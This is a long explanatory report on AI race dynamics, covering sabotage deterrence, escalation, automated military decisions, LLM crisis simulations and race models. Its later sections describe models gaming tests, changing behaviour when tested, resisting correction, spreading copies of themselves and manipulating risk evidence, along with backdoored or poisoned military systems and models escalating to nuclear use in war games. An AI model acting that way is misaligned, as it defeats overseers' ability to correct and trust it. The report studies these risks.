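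Abecassis has also watched people playing the United States and Chinese governments sabotage each other in tabletop exercises. Both sides usually kept developing AI, but more slowly. He did not see espionage, cyberwar or even physical strikes stop development, though he calls this a limited sample.

The threat of sabotage may not deter anyone if it puts only the project at risk. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made this point in a RAND commentary of March 2025, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals destroy it, so the state may as well try to complete it.

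Suppose ASI would be worth 100 to a state and the project to build it costs 5. The project is worth attempting if it has more than a 5% chance of surviving sabotage. If rivals also threatened wider attacks that would do another 50 in damage to the state whenever the project failed, that chance would have to be above about 37%. The threat of wider attacks is therefore a much stronger deterrent, but such attacks are also much more likely to start a war.

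Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to build ASI. If rivals reserved their worst threats for an intelligence recursion, the state might choose a slower and safer method. It would also have to divert money from research to protection.

A delay might be enough for a follower that is only a few months behind. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by eight months, the follower takes the lead. But the former leader would then have the same reason to sabotage the follower. If each side delayed the other equally, both would have more time to work on safety and neither would gain on the other. That would be tolerable as long as the sabotage stayed mild.

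### Dispersed and fortified projects

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a government could move its project underground, spread training across many sites, or rebuild what it lost to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take so much time and money that the government would fall behind. Its rivals could also treat the fortification as proof of hostile intentions. IAPS suggests a form of sabotage that physical fortification would not stop. China could plant hidden malicious code in an American model, or just claim to have done so, and the United States might not dare to use the model for military work.

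Partly protecting AI projects from attack could be worse than not protecting them at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on rivals having a range of threats, from mild to severe, and good cybersecurity would remove the milder ones. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable.

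If a laboratory were left so unprotected that Chinese spies could easily enter, it would also struggle to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep powerful AI away from terrorists. Private companies also have commercial reasons to protect their models, so a government that wanted them to stay vulnerable would have to overrule them.

### Escalation

The threat of retaliation might deter the sabotage itself. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of threat to show that vague red lines work. If such threats have protected the power grid, they might also protect data centres, which would make MAIM less credible.

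The RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near paranoia and be likely to misread what it saw. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ASI would create this danger with or without MAIM, and that a clear escalation ladder would at least let each side know what the other's actions meant. They also reject the charge that sabotage would be aggressive. They argue that the aggressor is the state seeking total dominance, and that diplomatic norms will change once governments understand this, just as governments came to accept MAD.

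An escalation ladder limits a conflict only if both sides agree which step they have reached. Data centres serve banks, hospitals and armed forces as well as AI developers, so the victim might see an attack on a training run as the start of a much larger war. Hendrycks and Khoja also acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

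In December 2025 Delaney reviewed the debate for IAPS and estimated a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had ASI. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. It would be 39% if every estimate were ten points higher and 15% if every estimate were ten points lower. He treats whether the resulting peace would last as a separate question.

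### Deterring the attack instead

MAIM uses the threat of an attack to deter an AI project. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways a state could deter such an attack: making it less likely to succeed (denial), making it more harmful to the attacker (punishment), and making peace more attractive (reassurance).

A simple comparison shows what each would change. An attack has a chance s of stopping the project, which would gain the attacker B, and a chance r of provoking retaliation, which would do the attacker harm H. The attacker loses A whatever the outcome. It attacks if **s × B > A + r × H**. In the table, A is 1 and H is 10.

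| Approach | s | B | r | Expected gain | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 10 | 0.3 | 6 | 4 | Attack |
| Denial | 0.3 | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 4 | No attack |
| Punishment | 0.6 | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 7 | No attack |
| Reassurance | 0.6 | 6 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 4 | No attack |

Denial includes hiding data centres, reinforcing them, defending them against missiles and keeping spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. The defender has to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can then target whatever remains unprotected. Mueller also warns that denial does not deter attacks that cost almost nothing. Suppose a secret cyberattack costs 0.1 and carries a 2% chance of retaliation that would cost 10. Its expected cost is 0.3, so even a 5% chance of success, with an expected benefit of 0.5, would justify it.

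Punishment is cheaper for the United States because it already pays for armed forces that can fight China. Retaliating only against the attacker's own AI industry would probably be too weak, since a state that was losing the race might gladly sacrifice its projects to destroy better ones. Nuclear weapons may deter a large attack, but few people would believe a threat to use them over minor sabotage. The victim also has to know who was responsible. If better investigation raised the chance of retaliation for the secret cyberattack from 2% to 10%, the attacker's expected loss would rise to 1.1 and the attack would no longer be worthwhile.

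Reassurance lowers B by making the rival less afraid of what will happen if it does nothing. Mueller cites Japan, which launched a disastrous war in 1941 partly out of desperation. He suggests measures such as joint AI development, exchanges of technology and greater openness. These work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave well. He thinks they are more promising in the near term with other countries than between the United States and China.

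Some of these measures conflict. A state cannot both protect its data centres fully and leave them exposed to reassure its rival. The missiles it needs for retaliation could also be used to attack first. Mueller therefore favours measures that support one approach without harming the others, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace cyberattacks. He also advises the state leading the race not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its army, though he admits that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to do so.

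### Resilience as an alternative

Frelinger and Mueller develop this thinking in their AGI Rideout strategy of April 2026. It aims to make sure that the United States could survive whatever happened, rather than to win the race or slow it. A more resilient AI industry would make a rival's sabotage less likely to succeed. If the United States could also counter a rival's AI-enabled forces well enough to withstand a Chinese lead, it would gain less by attacking a Chinese project and have less reason to rush its own. China might still find such defences threatening if they also made American forces better at attacking.

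Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI industry harder to disrupt. The promise and better intelligence would reduce fear, which lowers B, while resilience would lower s and preserve the ability to retaliate. Mazarr accepts that the promise would not be enough by itself. Continued investment could also undermine it, because Chinese officials might be unable to tell whether the United States was trying to keep up or to win.

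Mazarr's plan depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and in some fields long before others. If he is right, MAIM would add a risk of war for little benefit. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, which resilience might not withstand. But IAPS notes that China might not notice a very fast takeoff soon enough to respond, while a very slow one might never give the United States dominance. The case for MAIM is therefore strongest if the takeoff lasts months or a few years.

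A government could build spare data centres and get better at tracing cyberattacks before it knew how fast the change would be. Better tracing should worry only would-be attackers. Spare data centres are more controversial, because a rival that relied on sabotage for its safety could see them as preparation for a bid for dominance.

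## How uncertainty, speed and automation could start a war

A government might launch a preventive attack or sabotage a rival that it sees pulling far ahead, but a war could also start when neither side is close to a decisive military advantage. Each side might overestimate its own strength and refuse a deal, or fast automated systems and rushed officials might turn a small clash into a large one. This danger would remain even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence can survive superintelligence.

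### Misjudging the balance of power

During the Cold War, satellites photographed missile silos, bomber bases and submarine yards, so each superpower could count much of the other's arsenal, but photographs can't show how good a rival's AI is. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of AI are imprecise and often inaccurate, so even governments with the same information may disagree about who is ahead.

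Counting a rival's chips is the closest equivalent in AI to counting its missiles. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that governments can already make informed estimates of how much computing power a rival has. But a country may control data centres abroad, and a developer with better algorithms gets more out of each chip, so two countries with equal numbers of chips could have AI of very different quality.

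The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) explains that some governments and companies exaggerate their AI to deter enemies or attract investors, while others hide their capabilities to keep an advantage in the field. In a crisis, leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI may matter more than how well it works.

Overconfidence on both sides can make a deal impossible. In the earlier example, two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each expects 50 from a war (60 − 10), so an even split is just enough to satisfy both. If each thinks its chance is 65%, each expects 55, and no split can satisfy both because they would need at least 110 in total and there is only 100 to divide.

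In general, if the two sides put their own chances of winning at p_A and p_B, and war would cause them losses of c_A and c_B, no peaceful split satisfies both when **100 × (p_A + p_B − 1) > c_A + c_B**. The left-hand side is at most 100, when both are certain of victory, so a deal always exists if each side would lose 50 or more in a war. Two governments that expected any war to become nuclear would therefore not choose one out of overconfidence. But they might choose a blockade or a cyberattack from which they expected small losses, and then be unable to stop the escalation that followed.

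A state could correct its rival's overconfidence by showing what it can do, but some weapons stop working once the enemy knows about them. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. If American hackers were inside China's air-defence network, for example, they would stay quiet because China would remove them if it found out. In a crisis, China would then count on a network that the United States expected to switch off.

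### Would a faster race be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty is more dangerous than powerful AI. In *Racing Toward Clarity*, her chapter in a collection with colleagues, she calls the years before AGI the "pre-AGI zone", when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got, what they intend or what would provoke them. She compares this to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that faster and more open progress would shorten this dangerous period.

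Kreps also expects AGI to help keep the peace once it exists. It could forecast, for example, the economic damage from sanctions or the effect of a blockade on the target country's politics. Rival governments would build their own forecasting systems but could agree on common ways to test them. They might then at least agree on the likely consequences of a particular move. Kreps thinks uniform forecasts would be an advantage in a crisis, even though critics complain that AI makes writing and art more uniform.

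Kreps's argument assumes moderate transparency, in which governments and leading companies would see signs of each other's progress, such as test results and computing power in use, but not the full designs of the models. She admits that a country that opened up would be at a disadvantage if its rival did not, and that China might prefer secrecy. She hopes countries could start with small steps, such as tracking chips and measuring how much energy data centres use.

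Brundage thinks speed is dangerous both because hurried developers neglect safety and because governments would have little time to adapt. The superpowers had many years to develop the ideas, talks and agreements that made nuclear deterrence fairly stable, while AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent would have little time to find out whether the fear was justified. The collection's editors think the dispute depends partly on whether competition makes countries less open. If it does, a faster race would remove the transparency that Kreps's argument relies on.

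Shortening the ambiguous period would lower the total risk of war only if the rush didn't raise the yearly risk too much. If the yearly risk were 2%, the total risk over 15 years, the shortest wait for full AGI that Kreps assumes, would be about 26% (1 − 0.98¹⁵). Cutting the period to five years would reduce the total to about 10%. But if the rush raised the yearly risk above about 6%, five fast years would be more dangerous than 15 slow ones. Brundage expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, hurrying would bring less benefit because the wait would already be short.

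Openness cannot solve the commitment problem either, because it could confirm a government's fear of falling permanently behind. It helps most when the gap between rivals is smaller than they fear. Openness would also help in a slow race, where governments could publish the same test results and track the same chips, so Kreps makes a better case for openness than for speed.

### Less time to decide

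Automation can shorten every stage of a military decision. Software detects, analyses and reports possible threats faster, and commanders then feel they must respond faster. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this leaves less time for checking and may shift decisions from political leaders to smaller groups of officers.

Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to decide. If a president had ten minutes to respond to a warning and software cut the analysis from six minutes to one, the president would have nine minutes to think instead of four. But the armed forces could instead use the saved time to act earlier, and they would find it harder to wait if a rival was acting earlier too.

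In the extreme case, which Brundage calls a flash war, automated systems on both sides react to each other and do great damage before people understand what is happening. The name comes from the flash crash of May 2010, when trading programs helped drive American share prices sharply down within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped end the fall. Nobody could impose a similar pause on two countries' drones and missile defences unless both had agreed to it beforehand. In 2025, Brundage saw no public evidence that governments had done much to prepare, and he thought existing hotlines might be too slow.

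Faster systems also make more decisions, so rare errors become likely. If each decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a dangerous mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1% over ten decisions and about 63% over 1,000. In a slow crisis, officials can catch some of these mistakes before the other side responds.

### Trusting the machine's advice

In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the report was false. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more missiles.

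An officer with a better system might be less sceptical. People tend to defer to a machine they consider more capable than themselves, even when it is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists expects this automation bias to be especially strong under time pressure, and adds that officers who leave the analysis to software may lose the skill to check it. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that defence planners could rely on brittle recommendations whose reasoning they cannot inspect. Some people make the opposite mistake and ignore a useful system after seeing it fail.

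The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how fast AI-assisted targeting can be. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The average does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people could work at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before.

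One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The software reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026), Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

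The public evidence therefore cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the outdated intelligence, which could have misled a human planner too. It does show that having a person approve each strike is not enough to prevent a disaster. It is less useful for judging escalation between great powers, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and the war had already begun. The Federation of American Scientists notes that there are few, if any, real cases of AI supporting decisions in a nuclear crisis, so nobody can test such systems against experience.

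### Compromised systems

An enemy could exploit a country's trust in its own AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the enemy could corrupt the data a system learns from, give a working system false sensor readings, or flood it with so much junk data that it misses important signals. Corrupted training data might do no visible harm until a crisis, when the country most needs the system.

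A government whose early-warning system suddenly failed would have to decide whether the cause was a software fault or preparation for a nuclear attack. An adversary that disabled the system might have wanted only to hide a few aircraft, but the government could not know that. Leaders who merely suspected tampering might also distrust their own analysis and dismiss accurate evidence that the other side was standing down.

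### Handing over the launch decision

A government that feared losing the power to retaliate could let a machine launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Dead Hand system came close to this, though by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. Rendall and colleagues treat the system as a precedent and think that full automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind.

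Dead Hand gave leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because they could be sure that their forces would retaliate even after their deaths. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automating nuclear threats may also make them more credible, because fear cannot stop a machine from carrying them out. But such a machine would also carry out a mistaken launch, with no one like Petrov to overrule it.

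Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together in November 2024.

These pledges are useful but narrow, because they cover only the decision to use the weapons. Governments can still use AI for the warnings, assessments and options on which leaders base that decision. A president with ten minutes to decide and a single recommendation from a machine would still formally be in control. Other countries also cannot check whether a government keeps its pledge, because they cannot see how its command centres use AI.

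### Games with human players

Nobody has observed a real crisis over superintelligence, so researchers have people act one out. In the game *Intelligence Rising*, players, usually in four teams, run governments such as those of the United States and China and technology companies such as Google and Baidu, and compete to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on 43 of these games, held over four years.

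Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that cyber espionage was common in the game it describes, and that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. This fits the usual picture of a desperate follower better than it fits Burdette and Demelash's finding about leading states. The companies in the game generally raced too, and often told governments that safety mattered while giving it low priority themselves.

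The 43 games are weaker evidence than they might seem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues rely on what three facilitators remembered, not on a count of how often each event happened. The designers also built race-like conditions into the game, so it cannot show whether governments would start a race. One purpose of the game is to make players aware of catastrophic risks, which may have led the facilitators to notice and remember the most dangerous moments.

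### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can simulate far more crises if AI systems play the leaders. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models control eight invented nations, which could trade, negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Every model escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they acted differently when the scenario changed slightly.

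Payne, of King's College London, tested newer models in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other or copies of themselves, over 329 turns in total. Each model led one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

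The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. They readily threatened to attack the enemy's homeland but rarely did.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game, by choice) |
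| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, both by accident) |

The games were designed so that each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe than the model had chosen. Only the side that took the action knew when the escalation was accidental. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned them into all-out war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options.

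GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won 75%. A model that seems cautious in one test may therefore behave quite differently in another. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain all of the change.

The game's rules probably explain much of the aggression. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made concessions would have lost territory, so the lack of concessions may show only that the models played to win. In a real nuclear war, gaining territory would not make up for losing cities. The percentages are also rough because they come from only 21 games.

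Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, used a very different design in August 2026. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They threatened nuclear force in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

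The gap between 2% and Payne's 95% exists partly because each of his games included many decisions. The games lasted about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and an opponent that retaliates. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, which offered no way to win by escalating and no chance for a crisis to build.

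The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended nuclear threats or strikes 31% of the time when advising North Korea but only 10% when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese. The paper points out that Payne ran all his simulations in English.

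### What a game can show about a government

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes games for teaching or exploring from analytic games, which, like experiments, change one thing at a time and have enough rounds to test a hypothesis. *Intelligence Rising* is exploratory, so it can reveal moves planners had not thought of, such as a company playing two governments against each other, but not how likely those moves are. Jensen and colleagues' study is closer to an experiment, so it can show that the answer depends on the country.

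Neither kind of game can show how likely a real war is, because the players don't risk losing their families and country as a president would. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which suggests that leaders are far more cautious than the models in Payne's games. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also points out that 80 years is a short record and that leaders might not stay restrained under pressures they have not yet faced.

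The simulations are more direct evidence about AI advisers than about leaders. If a defence ministry asked a model for options in a crisis, inconsistent answers would matter a great deal, because the model might recommend a nuclear threat on one attempt and talks on the next. However, the ministry's version would have its own instructions and secret data, so it could behave differently from the public one. Testing may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that models' judgements about war change when someone is testing their values.

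Nobody can yet say whether a model that threatens nuclear force in 22% of its answers is more reckless than the officials it would advise, because Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their 151 scenarios. They recommend collecting some. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people on the same questions, but with an earlier generation of models and a scenario without nuclear options.

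## How racing could lead to loss of control

Officials can ignore or switch off an AI adviser that recommends a nuclear threat. Loss of control begins when people can no longer meaningfully constrain what a system does, even if it acts in ways nobody intended. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to ASI would make this more likely and more damaging. In their view, ASI would be dangerous under any circumstances, and rivalry would add to the danger.

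### Why an AI might resist correction

Developers train an AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, rather than writing its goals into it directly, and the reward measures that behaviour only roughly. A coding system rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to write good programs, but it may also learn to tamper with the tests. Rendall and colleagues point out that even when a trained system behaves well, its reasons for doing so are largely unknown. One system might aim to help its users and another only to get high scores, and the two would act alike until those goals conflicted. Testing may not reveal the difference, because the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

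A capable system has a reason to resist correction whatever its goal, because it can achieve little once it is switched off. More computing power and influence would also help with almost any goal. The system would not need to be conscious or hostile to behave this way. An ASI could spread copies of itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it on, so its developers would probably have to notice the problem before it became superintelligent.

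Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some philosophers think a superintelligence would arrive at the values of an impartial and perfectly rational person, but Rendall and colleagues reply that it might recognise those values without acting on them. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large risk to human existence or that it posed none.

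### What follows from a decisive advantage

Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control of an ASI that could defeat any army would be catastrophic. They also argue that an ASI could give a state a decisive advantage only if AI progressed very fast, because it would have to outmatch rival AI systems as well as armies. Such fast progress would leave little time to adapt control methods. In their view, rivalry would leave even less time, because states would move money and researchers from controlling AI to making it more capable, and might choose quicker but more dangerous ways to build ASI.

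Only the claim about rivalry gives a reason to think that racing itself is dangerous. The claims about catastrophe and speed would apply equally to a country that built ASI without competitors, and the claim about catastrophe is close to true by definition.

### Whether the advantage requires fast progress

A country could in principle gain a decisive advantage slowly. Suppose one country's military AI doubles in power every 12 months and its rival's every 15 months. If they start level, the leader will be four times as powerful after ten years and 16 times after twenty. Power never jumps suddenly in this example, and researchers have a full year to adapt their control methods to each doubling.

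In a footnote, Katzke and Futerman consider this possibility less likely than a jump, because the losing state would see defeat coming years ahead and could step in, and because gradual improvements would spread across borders.

Neither reason is conclusive. The losing state might see the danger and still be unable to stop it, because sabotage often only delays a project and nuclear weapons deter larger attacks. Slow progress would give researchers more time to work on control, but it would also give the losing state more time to start a war. And governments can slow the spread of technology by keeping models secret and restricting chip exports.

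Military power can also increase suddenly while AI improves steadily. In the example of 100 launchers, a small gain in accuracy turns a disarming strike from a probable failure into a near-certain success, and steady improvement in AI might provide that gain. So if AI would give a country a decisive advantage, very fast progress in AI is more likely, as Katzke and Futerman say, but the country could gain that advantage without it.

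Fast progress would be less dangerous if safety research sped up equally. *Against racing to AGI* explains how the two are related using a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built or deployed, and its safety range extends up to the most capable AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Safety research extends the range, and risk evaluation tracks both the frontier and the range. When the frontier is about to pass the range, the developer has to hold back, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint.

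AI could help extend the range by doing safety research, but some evaluations take a fixed amount of time. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of laboratory trials that test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. These take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that once AI can automate research, it may also do much of the work of assessing its own risks, so developers would have to consider whether it had manipulated the evidence.

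### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer a mathematical account of how rivalry reduces safety. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016. Their model has five rules:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from 0 to a maximum of µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
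3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds.

The letter *e* stands for enmity. At 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as Katzke and Futerman's survival-minded states would. When the maximum capability, µ, is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

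Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. For two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the outcome depends on what the teams know.

If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.98 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. But its AI has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Both teams therefore take full precautions, and the risk of disaster is zero.

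If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A weak team takes the most risk because it would probably lose otherwise. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster is one in three.

If both capabilities are public, the stronger team has to worry that the weaker one will win by cutting safety. Suppose their capabilities are 1.3 and 1.0. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.8, and the weaker team could beat it by choosing a safety level just below 0.2. That would give the weaker team nearly a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. The stronger team can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, the gap between their capabilities, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it had known only its own capability, it would have chosen 0.65, which leaves a 35%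 chance of disaster.

Public information can also make a race safer. If two teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4, the stronger one can see that it will win even with full precautions, so it takes them and there is no risk. If it knew only its own capability, it would choose a safety level of 0.9 and run a 10% risk. But in this version of the model, public information adds more risk in close races than it removes in uneven ones, and the average chance of disaster rises to five in twelve.

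The paper's formulas also give the risk under other conditions. Each row after the first changes only one condition.

| Conditions | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Less enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Skill matters less (µ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

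Nobody knows the real values of *e* or µ, or how much precautions slow a developer down, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk. It also complicates the case for openness between rivals. Sharing information about progress could prevent a war caused by overconfidence, but it could also show two rivals that they are close enough to gain from skipping precautions.

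### What later models change

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A higher score improves a state's odds by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is, which they call *m*. If state *i* has score *kᵢ* and state *j* has score *kⱼ*, the chance that *i* wins is

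**e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))**

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. A state that is ahead by 0.3 wins 57% of the time if *m* is 1, 86% if *m* is 6, and almost always if *m* is 20.

When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by skipping precautions, so it takes more of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races, where luck matters less, are usually more dangerous. They also find that making capabilities public generally makes a race safer than keeping them private, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. Openness makes the race more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive (above 6 on *m*, the measure of decisiveness, in their main example).

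They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials were much surer that a bomb was possible, and the United States greatly increased its spending. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 although some physicists still worried the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The history fits the model, but the war also explains much of the secrecy and haste.

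Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. If he is right, the temptation to cut corners is at its strongest. If AI's military benefits instead arrive gradually and rivals can catch up, both that temptation and the case for racing are weaker.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a case in which the loser's precautions affect everyone's safety. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but cannot secure safety by itself, so both take fewer. This version may fit AI better, because several developers train and release powerful systems before anyone has won.

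*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can wait to deploy a technology until they understand it better. In the model, a close race is not always the most dangerous. If the rivals are very hostile, a state that is behind but still has a chance of winning may risk deploying a technology it does not understand, and it becomes more careful if it catches up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is too weak to win by taking that risk, it waits.

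They also find that safety research can backfire. Suppose two states hold back a weapon because it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Researchers reduce this to 10%, and one of the states decides to deploy it. The chance of a disaster rises from zero to 10%. Reducing the weapon's risk further, to 1% for example, would do much less harm.

A shared danger may not deter racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the harm from a catastrophe can have no effect on each competitor's decision. Suppose two countries are racing, one or the other is certain to build ASI, and the chance of disaster is 10% whichever does. Neither country can lower that risk by letting the other go first, so the risk gives it no reason to do so. The same would be true if the chance were 50%. The risk does affect the decision if one country's restraint makes the other less likely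 to build ASI, or if one of them would build it more safely.

Newer work gives a different answer about secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies repeatedly choose how fast to advance. They find it harder to keep to a moderate pace when their capabilities are hidden. The results probably differ because the older model describes a single contest. In an ongoing contest, a company that slows down needs to see whether its rival has slowed down too.

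### Whether developers have weakened their safeguards

Anthropic's safety policy is the clearest recent case of a developer loosening a commitment because of competition. In earlier versions, the company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, the company will take some measures regardless of what its competitors do. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone.

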